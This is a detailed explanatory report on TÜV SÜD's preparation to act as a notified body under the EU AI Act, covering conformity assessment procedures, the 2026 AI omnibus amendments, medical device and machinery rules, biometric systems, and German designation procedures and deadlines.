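# TÜV SÜD's preparation to act as a notified body under the EU AI Act

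## When does the AI Act require a notified body?

TÜV SÜD is a testing, inspection and certification company based in Munich. It began in 1866 as an association for inspecting steam boilers and now has around 30,000 employees at more than 1,000 locations in approximately 50 countries (TÜV SÜD, 2026). EU law requires a notified body to check some products before they are sold. A notified body is an independent organisation that a member state has designated to carry out these checks under a particular EU law. TÜV SÜD is already a notified body for medical devices and machinery. It is preparing to become one for artificial intelligence under the EU AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689), for which a member state must also designate it. In November 2025, TÜV SÜD (2025) said the procedures for designating such bodies were still ongoing.

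How much work TÜV SÜD can expect depends on how often the Act requires a notified body, which is less often than many descriptions suggest. The Act, in force since 1 August 2024, sorts AI systems by risk. It prohibits some practices and places its strictest requirements for permitted systems on those it classes as "high-risk". *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues, 2026) points out that only high-risk systems need a conformity assessment. The provider, meaning the company that develops the system or has it developed and sells it under its own name, can often do this assessment itself. Article 43 of the Act, which assigns the procedures, requires a notified body in considerably fewer cases than the German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, and TÜV SÜD describe. The regulator's *Notification* page states that a notified body must take part whenever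 a system is high-risk, and TÜV SÜD's own press release makes much the same claim about "higher risk classes".

### From technical documentation to CE marking

A conformity assessment is the procedure that shows whether a product or AI system meets the legal requirements before it goes on sale. For high-risk AI, those requirements are in Chapter III, Section 2 of the Act and cover risk management, training data, documentation, record-keeping, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

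The provider prepares a quality management system and technical documentation, and someone then has to check both. The quality management system is the set of procedures the company uses to design, develop and test its AI. The technical documentation is a file that has to show how the particular system meets each requirement.

Under "internal control", the provider assesses its own AI system, and no outsider reviews the assessment before the system is sold. Springlex's *Annex VI Conformity assessment procedure based on internal control* reproduces the three steps: the provider verifies its own quality management system, examines its technical documentation against the requirements, and confirms that the development process and the plans for monitoring the system after sale match the documentation.

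The alternative is the procedure in Annex VII of the AI Act. The provider applies to a notified body of its choice and declares in writing that it has not lodged the same application with another, so it cannot apply to several at once and choose the most favourable decision. The notified body first assesses the quality management system, then the documentation of each AI system that the provider wants to sell. Where its task requires it, the notified body gets full access to the training, validation and testing data, remotely if necessary. It may demand further evidence or tests, and if the provider's tests do not satisfy it, it must run adequate tests itself. It can request access to the trained model and its parameters only after exhausting every other reasonable means of verification, and it must give reasons for the request.

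At the end of the assessment, the notified body either issues a certificate or refuses one with detailed reasons. If it refuses because of the training data, the provider must retrain the system before applying again. After certification, the provider must report any planned change that could affect compliance, and the notified body decides whether the change requires a new assessment or only a supplement to the certificate. The notified body also audits the quality management system periodically, with access to the premises where the system is developed, and may retest certified systems during those audits.

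The European Commission's *Article 47* requires the provider to draw up an EU declaration of conformity, whether or not a notified body checked the system, and to keep it available to the authorities for ten years. By drawing up the declaration, the provider assumes responsibility for compliance. A notified body's certificate supports the declaration but does not remove that responsibility. A product that falls under several EU laws needs only one declaration for all of them. The provider then affixes the CE marking, in digital form if it supplies the system digitally. If a notified body took part, the Commission's *Article 48* requires the body's identification number to follow the marking.

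### Two routes to high-risk status

According to the European Commission's *Article 6*, an AI system can be high-risk because of the product it belongs to or because of what people use it for.

The product route is based on Annex I of the Act, which lists EU laws on products such as toys, lifts, radio equipment, medical devices and vehicles. For this route to apply, the AI system must be a product covered by one of those laws, or a safety component of such a product. That law must also require a third-party conformity assessment of the product, meaning one by someone other than the manufacturer.

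A component is a safety component if the provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) illustrate the second case with software that optimises combustion in a household gas appliance. The software is meant to save energy, but it is still a safety component if a malfunction could produce carbon monoxide or a fire. Software that only learns when a household likes its heating on is not a safety component, because the worst outcome is a cold room or a higher bill.

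In July 2026 the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), generally known as the AI omnibus, added this distinction to the Act. AI used only for convenience, efficiency or similar aims unrelated to safety is not a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. The omnibus also narrowed the second condition. If a product needs a third-party check solely because of risks other than those to health and safety, such as interference with the radio spectrum, that requirement does not make the AI in it high-risk.

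Several product laws prescribe a third-party check but let the manufacturer skip it by applying harmonised standards, the European technical standards that give a presumption of conformity once they are cited in the EU's Official Journal. Under the Commission's draft, such a law still "requires" the check, so the second condition is met. The manufacturer may choose a procedure but may not use that choice to decide its own product's risk class. The draft was open for consultation until 23 July 2026, so it settles little by itself. But the preamble to the EU's new Toys Safety Regulation contains the same reading, and the omnibus presupposes it, since its rules cover how makers of high-risk products may use this option. It therefore seems safe to conclude that a product can be high-risk even if no notified body ever assesses it.

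A system can also be high-risk because its use is listed in Annex III. The list includes uses in biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment and law enforcement, where fundamental rights are as much a concern as physical safety. A listed system is exempt if it poses no significant risk of harm and does only limited work, such as a narrow procedural task or preparing an assessment that a person then makes. The provider decides whether the exemption applies, but must document that decision and register the system. Systems that profile people are never exempt.

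### Annex III: only biometric systems

The European Commission's *Article 43* prescribes internal control, which doesn't involve a notified body, for seven of the eight areas in Annex III. A company that sells software for ranking job applicants or marking examinations therefore assesses its own system. The Commission can change this through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation. Before doing so, it must consider how well internal control works and whether notified bodies have the capacity to take on more work.

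The exception is biometrics, which covers remote biometric identification, biometric categorisation and emotion recognition. One example of remote biometric identification, from the European Commission's *Biometrics* page, is software that searches media archives for the faces or voices of selected public figures.

For these systems Article 43(1) ties the procedure to standards. A provider that has fully applied harmonised standards, or the "common specifications" that the Commission can adopt in their place, may choose between internal control and a notified body. It loses the choice in four situations:

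- No harmonised standards exist and no common specifications are available.
- The provider has applied the harmonised standard only in part, or not at all.
- Common specifications exist in place of missing standards, but the provider has not applied them.
- The Official Journal cites a standard with a restriction. The notified body is then compulsory only for the restricted part.

The first situation matters most for the coming years, because the standards are late. Until they or common specifications are available, every provider of a high-risk biometric system has to go through the procedure in Annex VII. After that, a provider can follow them and do without an outside assessor. Demand for compulsory assessments could well be highest at the beginning and fall afterwards, which is a risk for anyone hiring specialists to carry them out.

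When a biometric system is intended for police, immigration or asylum authorities or the EU's own institutions, the market surveillance authority (the public body that polices products already on sale) acts as the notified body instead of a private company. The omnibus adds another exception. Under its preamble, the Commission is responsible for the pre-market assessment of systems that its AI Office supervises and that need a third-party check. The systems the AI Office supervises include, with exceptions, those that a company builds on its own general-purpose AI model.

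### Annex I: the product's own law decides

For AI in products, the Act mostly relies on existing conformity assessment procedures. Article 43(3) covers the products in Section A of Annex I. The Act's high-risk requirements apply directly to these products, but apply to Section B products only through the law of their sector. For a Section A product, the provider follows the conformity assessment procedure in the product's own law, and the AI requirements become part of that procedure.

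Most of these laws draw on a set of eight modules, labelled A to H, from a 2008 EU decision. In module A the manufacturer does the whole assessment itself. In module B a notified body examines the design, and a further module then covers production. Module H1 involves a notified body in both phases, and Annex VII of the AI Act largely copies it, according to Jacobs and colleagues. The medical device regulations, the MDR and the IVDR, have their own procedures. Lawmakers are supposed to pick stricter modules for riskier and more complex products.

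Jacobs and colleagues, who work at DAkkS, Germany's national accreditation body, argue that this borrowing gives too little weight to risks that come specifically from AI. Product laws grade a product by the hazards their drafters had in mind, and those grades then determine whether the AI inside counts as high-risk. The Commission largely accepts this premise in its draft guidelines, which state that the AI Act does not alter a product's risk profile and builds on the classification the sector already uses. It defends the approach on the grounds that it spares manufacturers a duplicate assessment. That is a fair reason for having one procedure, but it does not explain why a classification that predates the AI should decide whether anyone examines it.

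The article was completed before the omnibus became law. In the omnibus, the European Parliament and Council kept the reliance on product law but added more AI-specific checks. The amended Article 43(3) adds an assessment of the provider's quality management system for AI and the related periodic audits. The rules on access to data and models, on extra tests and on retraining already applied to these products and still do.

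The amendment also deals with a fear among manufacturers, that an AI safety component would by itself push a product into third-party assessment. It does not. If the product law offers a choice of procedures, high-risk status leaves that choice in place. The price is a second set of standards. A manufacturer may do without a notified body only if

1. the product law allows it to rely on its own assessment when it applies harmonised standards,
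2. it has applied harmonised standards that cover all the relevant requirements of that law, and
3. it has also applied harmonised standards or common specifications that cover all the AI requirements in Section 2.

The Toys Safety Regulation lets the makers of certain toys use module A if they have followed harmonised standards that cover every relevant safety requirement. If such a toy has an AI system as a safety component, its maker must also meet the third condition. When the AI standards are missing or cover only some of the requirements, the maker needs a notified body even if nothing is wrong with the toy. The need for an outside check can therefore come from a gap in the standards rather than from high-risk status itself. Where the product law offers no such option, as for many medical devices, a notified body is compulsory whatever standards the manufacturer has followed.

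A system can fall under both a Section A product law and Annex III, for example a medical device that also recognises emotions. In such cases, the omnibus gives precedence to the product law.

### When the obligations begin

None of these checks is compulsory yet. The high-risk rules apply from 2 December 2027 to systems under Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to systems under Annex I. The original 2024 Act had set these dates at 2 August 2026 and 2 August 2027 respectively. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent guide to the amendments, puts the delay at 16 months for Annex III systems and 12 months for Annex I systems. The Parliament and Council justified the delay by saying that the standards were late, as were the national authorities that are to oversee the system.

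A high-risk system already on the market before the new obligations start to apply to it is exempt from them until its design changes significantly. This exemption covers the type and model, so a provider that lawfully sold even one unit before that date can keep selling identical ones without new certification. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. For other existing systems, the need for an assessment arises with the first new model or substantial redesign after the deadline.

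## Which AI products could TÜV SÜD assess?

The AI products TÜV SÜD could assess depend largely on the products it already certifies. AI in a product goes through that product's own procedure, so a body that may not certify lifts cannot certify the AI in a lift. Under Article 28, as amended by the omnibus, a designation under the AI Act covers every Section A law for which the body already holds a designation. Biometric systems are the exception, because no product law covers them.

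Eleven product laws remain in Section A of Annex I. They cover toys, recreational craft, lifts, equipment for explosive atmospheres, radio equipment, pressure equipment, cableways, personal protective equipment, gas appliances, medical devices and in vitro diagnostics (tests on samples such as blood). Section B covers vehicles, aircraft, marine equipment, railways and, since July 2026, machinery. Hardly any of the AI Act applies directly to Section B products. The main exceptions are the rule for classifying their AI as high-risk and a new article on testing in real-world conditions. The Act's rules on notified bodies do not apply to these products, so their assessors need no designation under it.

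Member states designate individual companies as notified bodies, and the Commission's public database, NANDO, lists them by company. The two most relevant companies in the TÜV SÜD group are TÜV SÜD Product Service GmbH (number 0123), which covers medical devices, in vitro diagnostics and machinery, and TÜV SÜD Industrie Service GmbH (number 0036), which covers lifts and pressure equipment. AI with a safety function is probably still rare in lifts and boilers, so medical devices are likely to bring the group most of its AI Act work as long as they stay in Section A of Annex I.

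### Medical devices: one assessment under two laws

The MDR sorts devices into four risk classes, I, IIa, IIb and III. Manufacturers of most class I devices assess their own products, but those in class IIa and above need a notified body. For these devices, TÜV SÜD audits the manufacturer's quality management system, examines technical documentation and clinical evidence, issues certificates that last up to five years, and keeps auditing during that time. It has many competitors. By December 2025 member states had designated 51 notified bodies under the MDR, though only 19 under the IVDR, according to the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025).

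Software that reads chest CT scans and marks possible lung tumours for a radiologist is a medical device because its maker intends it for diagnosis. A missed tumour can seriously harm a patient, so the software would probably fall into class IIb. It therefore needs a notified body, and since the device is itself an AI system, it is also high-risk under the AI Act.

The company applies to TÜV SÜD and follows the MDR procedure, which now includes the AI requirements. It does not need a second quality management system, because the European Parliament and Council confirmed in the omnibus that a manufacturer may add the AI elements to the one it already runs for its devices. Before the omnibus, in June 2025, the Medical Device Coordination Group (the national device regulators) and the EU's AI Board issued guidance that encouraged manufacturers to include AI testing and documentation in their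 existing MDR files. Under the omnibus, the Commission has until 1 August 2027 to publish guidelines on combining the two sets of obligations.

Under the MDR, TÜV SÜD has to assess how many tumours the software finds, how often it raises a false alarm, and whether the benefit to patients outweighs the risk. The AI Act adds requirements aimed at risks specific to AI. The preamble to the omnibus names bias, unpredictable behaviour, poor robustness or accuracy, vulnerability to attack and lack of transparency.

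Data governance is probably the largest addition. TÜV SÜD would have to check how the company selected and labelled its scans, and whether they represent the patients on whom hospitals will use the software. If most of the training scans came from one manufacturer's scanners, or from older men who smoked, the software may perform worse on younger women examined with a different machine, even if its average results are good. Looking for bias can require sensitive information, such as patients' ethnic origin. The omnibus lets the company process such data for this purpose, but only if synthetic or anonymised data would not be enough. The company must restrict access to the data, and must delete them once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first.

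The other additions are easier to picture:

- Logging means that the software automatically records events while it runs. After a missed diagnosis, the hospital and the manufacturer should be able to find out which version analysed the scan and what it marked.
- For human oversight, the radiologist must be able to understand the software's limits and overrule it. TÜV SÜD would also look at whether the display encourages people to accept the marks without checking them.
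- Robustness concerns what happens with a blurred image, an unfamiliar scanner or a file that someone has manipulated.
- The quality management system must contain procedures for handling data, testing the AI and monitoring it after sale.

Much of this will be familiar to a medical device assessor, since the MDR already requires risk management, software validation and monitoring after sale. Judging a training dataset will be less familiar. Once TÜV SÜD finds that the software meets the requirements of both the MDR and the AI Act, the manufacturer can sell it with the CE marking and TÜV SÜD's number, 0123.

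To remove real overlaps, the omnibus also requires the Commission to adopt delegated acts by 2 August 2027. These must specify where manufacturers of Section A products can skip particular AI Act requirements because the product law protects people at least as well. For the lung software, some of the risk management rules look like candidates. The data rules look less likely to qualify unless the MDR gains equivalent rules.

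### Machinery: the AI rules move into machinery law

TÜV SÜD was the first notified body the Commission listed in NANDO for the Machinery Regulation, which replaces the 2006 Machinery Directive and applies from 20 January 2027. The Regulation expressly covers software and AI that perform safety functions. Its Annex I, which is unrelated to Annex I of the AI Act, lists machinery with a serious inherent risk. The list includes safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behavior" and machines that contain them. One example would be a camera system that uses machine learning to recognise a hand near a saw blade and then stops the motor.

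These learning systems are in Part A of that list, so they need a notified body even if the manufacturer has followed every available standard. Part B machines don't need one if the manufacturer applies harmonised standards. TÜV SÜD can offer all three procedures that involve a notified body: examining a type of machine (module B), assessing the manufacturer's full quality assurance system (module H), and verifying a single unit (module G). Module G is new in machinery law and suits a machine built only once.

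The phrase "self-evolving" clearly covers a system that keeps learning while in use in a factory, but it is debatable whether it covers a model that the manufacturer trains once and freezes before sale. Freezing the model is a simpler way to keep a safety function predictable. How the phrase is interpreted will affect how many manufacturers have to use a body like TÜV SÜD.

Under the original AI Act, machinery was in Section A, and the maker of the saw would have faced the same kind of combined assessment as the maker of the lung software. The Parliament and Council moved machinery to Section B because they expected the AI Act and machinery law to overlap and wanted simpler rules for the sector. TÜV SÜD will therefore assess the saw's AI under machinery law, using its machinery designation.

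The Commission must instead adopt delegated acts that add the AI requirements to the health and safety requirements in Annex III of the Machinery Regulation. These acts must reflect the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems and its provisions on quality management, log storage, monitoring after sale and serious incident reporting. They must apply by 2 August 2028, when the AI Act's own rules for high-risk products start to apply. Until machinery has its own AI standards, manufacturers may rely on the ones for the AI Act.

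For an interval of up to 18 months from January 2027, TÜV SÜD can therefore certify a learning safety function under a law that does not yet contain the AI Act's rules on training data. Annex VII of the AI Act gives notified bodies the right to inspect training data and models, and requires manufacturers to retrain after a refusal. The preamble to the omnibus does not include Annex VII among the provisions for the Commission to carry over. Even after the interval ends, TÜV SÜD's powers over the saw will depend on what machinery law provides, and may well be weaker than its powers over the lung software.

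### The proposal to move medical devices

The MDR and IVDR may also move from Section A to Section B, under a reform the European Commission proposed in December 2025, COM(2025) 1023. Manufacturers of high-risk AI medical devices would then no longer have to comply with the AI Act as well as the device rules. Trevino explains in *Everyone Is Only Reading The MDR Half Of Europe's Reform*, a guest column for the medical device industry, that the Commission would instead add AI requirements to the device rules through delegated or implementing acts. Trevino adds that the boundary between the two sets of rules is a matter of interpretation until those acts exist.

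TÜV SÜD would still assess the lung software, but only under the MDR. Its designation under the AI Act would then matter only for the other Section A products and for biometrics. Together with the transfer of machinery, this change would remove the two sectors where TÜV SÜD has the clearest AI business from the system it is preparing for.

The rest of the reform would reduce TÜV SÜD's work more directly. Some software would move to a lower risk class. If a program moved to class I and no longer needed a notified body, its AI would also no longer be high-risk under the product route, since that status depends on a third-party check. For devices in classes IIa and IIb, the notified body would examine the technical documentation of only one representative device, which could cover a manufacturer's entire portfolio. Surveillance audits would take place only every two years if no safety problems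 had come up. Unannounced audits would need a specific cause, and certificates would no longer expire after five years.

Pharmazeutische Zeitung's *EU plant einfachere Zulassung von Medizinprodukten* reports that the European Parliament's health committee adopted its position on the reform on 3 December 2026. The TÜV-Verband, the association of the German TÜV companies, warned the same day that exemptions from the AI Act and fewer independent checks could create new risks for patients. It would probably not have objected to exemptions if the committee had rejected the transfer, so the adopted text probably keeps some kind of exemption. But the warning doesn't show whether the committee accepted the complete move to Section B or attached conditions to it. In September, Trevino expected the full Parliament to vote around the new year. The Parliament must then agree on a text with the member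 states in the Council.

Manufacturers object to complying with two laws for one product. *Revision proposal is first step towards fixing Europe’s complex Medical Devices* (2025), from the manufacturers' association MedTech Europe, blames the existing device rules, the MDR and IVDR, for certification bottlenecks, fewer products for patients and unsustainable pressure on small firms, which make up around 90% of the industry. The AI Act would add a second set of requirements, enforced by assessors who need a second designation. RAPS's *Experts call for streamlined EU AI framework, urge greater literacy*, a conference report from a society of regulatory professionals, records similar calls for simpler rules from a panel on AI in healthcare products.

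The Commission found broad support for simplification when it asked for evidence, including for making the device rules and the AI Act more consistent. But about 61% of the 427 submissions came from companies and business associations, while five came from notified bodies and one from a consumer organisation. The Commission also decided against an impact assessment. It estimates that the whole reform, which covers far more than AI, would save more than €3 billion a year.

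Section A already prescribes one assessment rather than two, which weakens the case against double regulation. In the omnibus, the Parliament and Council even stated that the AI Act complements the product laws without duplicating them, although they gave overlap as a reason for moving machinery. Taking medical devices out of the Act would spare manufacturers a second body of rules and standards, which would help small companies in particular. But the delegated acts due by August 2027 could achieve part of this without removing the whole sector. Trevino reports that even MedTech Europe thinks the wording on AI does not yet provide the necessary legal clarity.

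The TÜV association, TÜV-Verband, mainly objects to what it calls a "sector exit". In its September 2026 press release *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR*, it asks how politicians can demand tests for AI while deleting the rules for them. In an earlier release, *Medizinprodukte*, it accuses the Commission of abandoning the precautionary principle by largely abolishing unannounced audits and reducing other controls.

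The association's members, including TÜV SÜD, sell these audits, so its position on audits serves their financial interest. They have a less direct commercial interest in its argument about the AI Act, because they would still assess AI devices under the MDR. The strength of that objection depends mostly on what the Commission would put in the AI Act's place. If the delegated acts reproduced the rules on data, logging and oversight on time, patients would lose little. For machinery, the law specifies what those acts must contain and sets a deadline. If medical devices were transferred without the same two guarantees, much of the association's concern would be justified.

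### Biometric systems

Biometrics would be a new line of work for TÜV SÜD. It cannot extend an existing product role to cover biometric systems, so it needs a designation under the AI Act specifically for them.

The biometrics category in Annex III excludes systems that only verify that people are who they claim to be, such as face unlock on a phone. The Act also bans emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons, and software that uses biometric data to infer traits such as political opinions or sexual orientation. TÜV SÜD's remaining possible customers include providers of software that identifies banned visitors at a stadium or estimates people's mood in a market research study, provided that data protection law allows these uses.

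Public authorities carry out some of the remaining assessments, including those of systems for the police. A provider that sells face recognition only to police forces therefore cannot use TÜV SÜD for this assessment. The European Data Protection Supervisor assesses systems intended for the EU's own institutions.

Under the omnibus, TÜV SÜD also could not assess systems that the Commission's AI Office supervises. With some exceptions, these include systems built on a general-purpose AI model from another company in the same corporate group, and systems that form part of a very large online platform or search engine. This leaves TÜV SÜD mainly with specialist providers that sell to private operators, and even they may need it only until harmonised standards are available.

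## How would TÜV SÜD be designated?

Before a TÜV SÜD company can act as a notified body under the AI Act, it has to apply to a national authority, pass that authority's assessment, and wait while the Commission and the other member states decide whether to object. The EU rules for this have applied since 2 August 2025, according to the Bundesnetzagentur. Germany was supposed to have its implementing law in place by the same date, as the federal government acknowledged when it presented its draft (Bundestag *Drucksache 21/4594*). The law, called the KI-MIG, appeared in the official gazette on 28 July 2026, almost a year late. The delay probably helps explain why TÜV SÜD still described the designation procedures as ongoing in November 2025.

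### Where each company would apply

A company applies in the member state where it is established. For AI in Section A products, the KI-MIG gives the task to whichever authority already designates notified bodies under the product's own law. The government wanted to spare companies a second set of authorities. The law itself, in the Bundesgesetzblatt's *Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* (2026), names very few authorities, so most of the answers come from existing product law:

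- For medical devices and in vitro diagnostics, the authority is the ZLG, a joint office of the German states (the Länder) in Bonn. TÜV SÜD Product Service would apply there.
- For lifts and pressure equipment, it is the ZLS, the states' joint office for safety technology in Munich. TÜV SÜD Industrie Service would apply there. The ZLS also covers toys, recreational craft, equipment for explosive atmospheres, personal protective equipment and gas appliances.
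- For radio equipment, it is the Bundesnetzagentur.
- For cableways, the KI-MIG leaves the choice to the Länder.
- For biometric systems, it will be the authority that Germany has to name under the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the cybersecurity of digital products. Until then, the Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) does the job. Any TÜV SÜD company could apply, since no existing product designation is involved.

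Product Service and Industrie Service would each need their own designation, though not for machinery, which is now in Section B.

The government expected designation to be a small job. It estimated 1,600 working hours a year at the Bundesnetzagentur and about 1,380 at the BSI, or roughly one official each, but warned that its staffing estimates were uncertain. These figures don't cover the ZLG, which would handle what is probably TÜV SÜD's most important application. The KI-MIG sets up a centre at the Bundesnetzagentur that advises the other authorities on complex decisions if they ask. The TÜV-Verband welcomed the law in a press release carried by Mittelstand Cafe's *KI-MIG* (2026), but called for efficient notification processes to be developed quickly.

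### The application and its scope

The company must describe its assessment activities, the conformity assessment modules it would use and the types of AI system it claims to be competent to assess. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 29*, it also submits an accreditation certificate if it has one. Otherwise, it must provide all the documents the authority needs to verify and monitor its compliance. A body already designated under other EU laws adds the documents for those designations, which the authority can use to speed up the procedure.

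*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), the AI omnibus, added Annex XIV, a list of codes for describing types of AI system. AIP codes refer to the product law, AIB codes to one of the three kinds of biometric system, and AIH codes to the technology.

The software that looks for lung tumours on CT scans falls under code AIP 0111 because it is a medical device, and under AIH 0204 because it uses machine learning to process images. TÜV SÜD would need both codes to assess it. A body with AIP 0111 that had shown competence only in AI for text, AIH 0203, could not assess the software. If the manufacturer added a language model that drafts the radiologist's report, the software would probably also need AIH 0301, the code for generative AI.

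The technology codes are likely to be the harder part for TÜV SÜD. Its existing designations already show that it knows the product laws, but the AIH codes are new and broad. AIH 0204 covers every machine learning system that processes images or video, from CT scans to footage of lift doors, so the product code has to show that the assessors understand the setting where the system is used.

The omnibus simplified applications, so a body with designations under several Section A laws now applies once under the AI Act for all of them. Product Service would therefore not need separate AI designations for medical devices and in vitro diagnostics, and it would apply to the ZLG, which is responsible for both. If a company's product designations come from both the ZLG and the ZLS, the KI-MIG's rules on notifying authorities don't settle which of the two should receive the application.

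The second change is the "single application", which combines designation under the AI Act with designation under a product law in one assessment. Existing notified bodies can use it too, but only if the product law provides for such a procedure. The preamble to the omnibus mentions the MDR and IVDR as examples. Yet both predate the AI Act, and the omnibus did not amend them, so it is doubtful whether TÜV SÜD can use the combined procedure for medical devices yet. Lawmakers could add it in the MDR reform, although the same reform may take these devices out of the AI Act's designation system. In the meantime, TÜV SÜD can reuse its existing documents in an ordinary application.

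### What the authority checks

The authority assesses the applicant against the European Commission's *Article 31*, whose strictest rules concern independence. A notified body must be independent of the provider whose system it assesses, the provider's competitors and anyone else with an economic interest in the system. The body, its top management and its assessors may not be directly involved in designing, developing, marketing or using high-risk AI, although the body may use systems that have passed an assessment if it needs them for its own operations. They also may not do anything else that could compromise their judgement, including consultancy. TÜV SÜD could therefore not advise the maker of the lung software on how to fix its training data and then certify the result.

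This rule will matter for the paid pre-assessments that TÜV SÜD already offers. The ban applies to the notified body and its people, and does not expressly mention sister companies in the same group. But the body must protect its impartiality throughout its organisation, so moving the advice to another TÜV SÜD company might not be enough to comply.

A notified body must have permanent access to enough administrative, technical, legal and scientific staff who know the relevant types of AI, data and data processing, and the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. It may have outside specialists do part of the work, but its own staff must be able to judge the results. For the lung software, TÜV SÜD could presumably ask a university laboratory to test the model, but someone at TÜV SÜD would have to be able to recognise a badly designed test.

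The remaining requirements are more routine for an established testing company. The body needs liability insurance unless the state assumes liability. Its staff are bound by professional secrecy, and its cybersecurity must be adequate, which is important because it may receive patient scans and access to trained models. It must consider a provider's size and the complexity of the system. It must also take part in European standardisation, directly or through a representative, or at least keep up with the relevant standards.

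The authority must also meet standards. Under the European Commission's *Article 28*, the people who decide on a notification must be different from those who assessed the applicant. The authority may not sell consultancy or compete with the bodies it supervises, and it needs enough staff with expertise in fields such as AI and law. In the explanatory notes to its draft, the German government predicted a shortage of AI specialists, so the authorities and TÜV SÜD may try to hire the same people.

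### Accreditation and the DEKRA example

Accreditation can support an application, but it does not give a company the powers of a notified body. Readers could easily miss this difference in an announcement by DEKRA (2026), a German competitor of TÜV SÜD. On 10 March 2026, DEKRA described itself as the first certification body accredited for biometric AI under the AI Act. The accreditation covers all three kinds of biometric system that now have AIB codes.

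The Dutch Accreditation Council (RvA) granted the accreditation. Accreditation bodies in the EU normally accredit companies in their own country, so the applicant was presumably a Dutch company in the DEKRA group. The announcement states that DEKRA "is now authorized to conduct conformity assessment" on these systems, but it does not mention a designation by the Netherlands or any other member state. Without one, DEKRA has official confirmation of its competence but cannot issue the certificates that the AI Act requires. The accreditation is still useful because a notifying authority can rely on it instead of collecting all the evidence itself.

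The role of accreditation in Germany depends on the field. For biometrics, the KI-MIG assigns the assessment and monitoring of applicants to DAkkS, the national accreditation body, while the BSI decides whether to designate them. For Section A products, the organisations that already assess notified bodies under the product laws also assess them for AI. TÜV SÜD would therefore deal with DAkkS to certify face recognition, but for the lung software it would deal with the ZLG, which both assesses and designates medical device bodies.

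### Notification, objections and monitoring

If the authority is satisfied, it grants the company the power to carry out assessments and notifies the Commission and the other member states through the Commission's electronic system. In Germany this power takes effect only once it is clear that neither the Commission nor another member state objects. The authority can attach conditions, limit how long the power lasts or reserve the right to revoke it.

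artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 30* gives the others two weeks to object if the notification includes an accreditation certificate, and two months if it rests on other evidence. If someone objects, the Commission consults the member states concerned and the company, then decides whether the authorisation is justified. A certificate shortens the objection period by about six weeks, which is a small advantage if the assessment before it takes a year or more, so accreditation is probably more valuable as evidence than as a way to shorten the wait.

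After designation, the authority would continue to monitor TÜV SÜD, which would have to keep its documents up to date. To add a type of AI to its scope, TÜV SÜD would have to go through application and notification again, for example if it first obtained the code for images and later wanted to assess generative AI. It therefore has a reason to apply for a broad scope from the start, although it must prove its competence for every code it requests.

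If the authority has good reason to believe that a notified body no longer meets the requirements, it must investigate and give the body a chance to respond. It can then restrict, suspend or withdraw the designation, depending on how serious the failure is. Under *Article 36* (artificialintelligenceact.eu), the body must inform the affected providers within ten days, and the authority must require the body to withdraw or suspend any certificates it should not have issued.

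If a notified body's designation is withdrawn, the certificates it properly issued stay valid for nine months, but only if the national authority confirms that the systems pose no risk and another notified body takes responsibility for them in writing. That second body must complete its own assessment within 12 months of the withdrawal. Authorities can extend the nine months in three-month steps, by up to a year in total. If TÜV SÜD lost its designation, the maker of the lung software would have to find a replacement quickly, with few assessors to choose from.

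### The temporary power to assess AI

The amended Article 43(3) lets notified bodies already designated under a Section A law check high-risk AI against the Act's requirements before they have an AI designation. To qualify, a body must already have been assessed by the authority, as part of its existing notification, on whether it complies with four paragraphs of Article 31. These cover independence from providers, the ban on development and consultancy, professional integrity and competence, and staff with knowledge of AI.

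TÜV SÜD should have little trouble with independence, because the MDR has similar rules. The staffing condition is harder to satisfy because it includes knowledge of the AI Act's own requirements, and Product Service received its MDR designation in May 2019, five years before the Act existed. Unless the ZLG has assessed that knowledge in a later review, it is hard to see how the existing notification could prove it. If the condition is read strictly, hardly any established body could use the power, which lawmakers presumably did not intend. TÜV SÜD would still need to know how the ZLG reads the condition before relying on the power.

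Bodies covered by this rule must apply for full designation by 28 January 2028. Article 43(3) sets this deadline but gives no end date for the temporary power. Recital 18 of the omnibus, however, describes a power that lasts "for 18 months from 27 July 2026", which is until late January 2028. If Product Service applied in mid-January 2028 and the ZLG were still assessing the application in March, Product Service's temporary power would have expired under the recital, but under the article it would have met its only deadline and could apparently continue.

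The article should carry more weight, because recitals help to interpret EU law but cannot override its provisions. The dates also support this reading. The rules for Annex I products become compulsory on 2 August 2028, so if the power ended in January, it would lapse six months before any manufacturer needed a certificate under the Act.

The stricter view is also reasonable. Under Annex XIV, only bodies designated under the AI Act may carry out the Act's conformity assessments, which suggests that any exception should be short. Without an end date, a body could also keep certifying for years because its authority was slow. Article 43(3) does not specify what happens if the authority rejects the application, or whether certificates issued in the meantime remain valid. A body with a pending application would probably be allowed to continue, but manufacturers may not want to base a product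 launch on that assumption.

### Could TÜV SÜD be designated in time?

TÜV SÜD's designation under the MDR took 18 months, from November 2017 to May 2019. If the AI procedure took as long, an application on the last permitted day would lead to designation in July 2029, a year after the Annex I rules start to apply. If the temporary power had ended in January 2028, Product Service would be unable to certify new high-risk AI devices during that year. To be designated by August 2028 at the same pace, it would have to apply by the beginning of February 2027.

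The schedule is even tighter for biometric systems, whose rules apply from 2 December 2027. The temporary power does not cover them because it depends on a product designation. If designation took as long as under the MDR, a company would have had to apply in June 2026 to be designated by then, before the KI-MIG had given the BSI the task.

Designation under the AI Act may well be faster than it was under the MDR. When the MDR was introduced, every medical device body that wanted to continue needed a new designation, and experts from the Commission and other member states joined the national authority in assessing each one. The AI Act does not require these joint assessments. The ZLG also already knows TÜV SÜD, can reuse documents from its existing designation, and can concentrate on the AI-specific requirements.

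Designation could take longer, though, because the German authorities have had this task only since July 2026 and have little experience with it. Every existing notified body that wants to assess AI in Section A products also has the same deadline in January 2028, and if many apply in the last few months, a small number of officials will have to handle all the applications. A body that applies early in 2027 could plausibly be designated before August 2028, but this seems unlikely for one that waits until the deadline.

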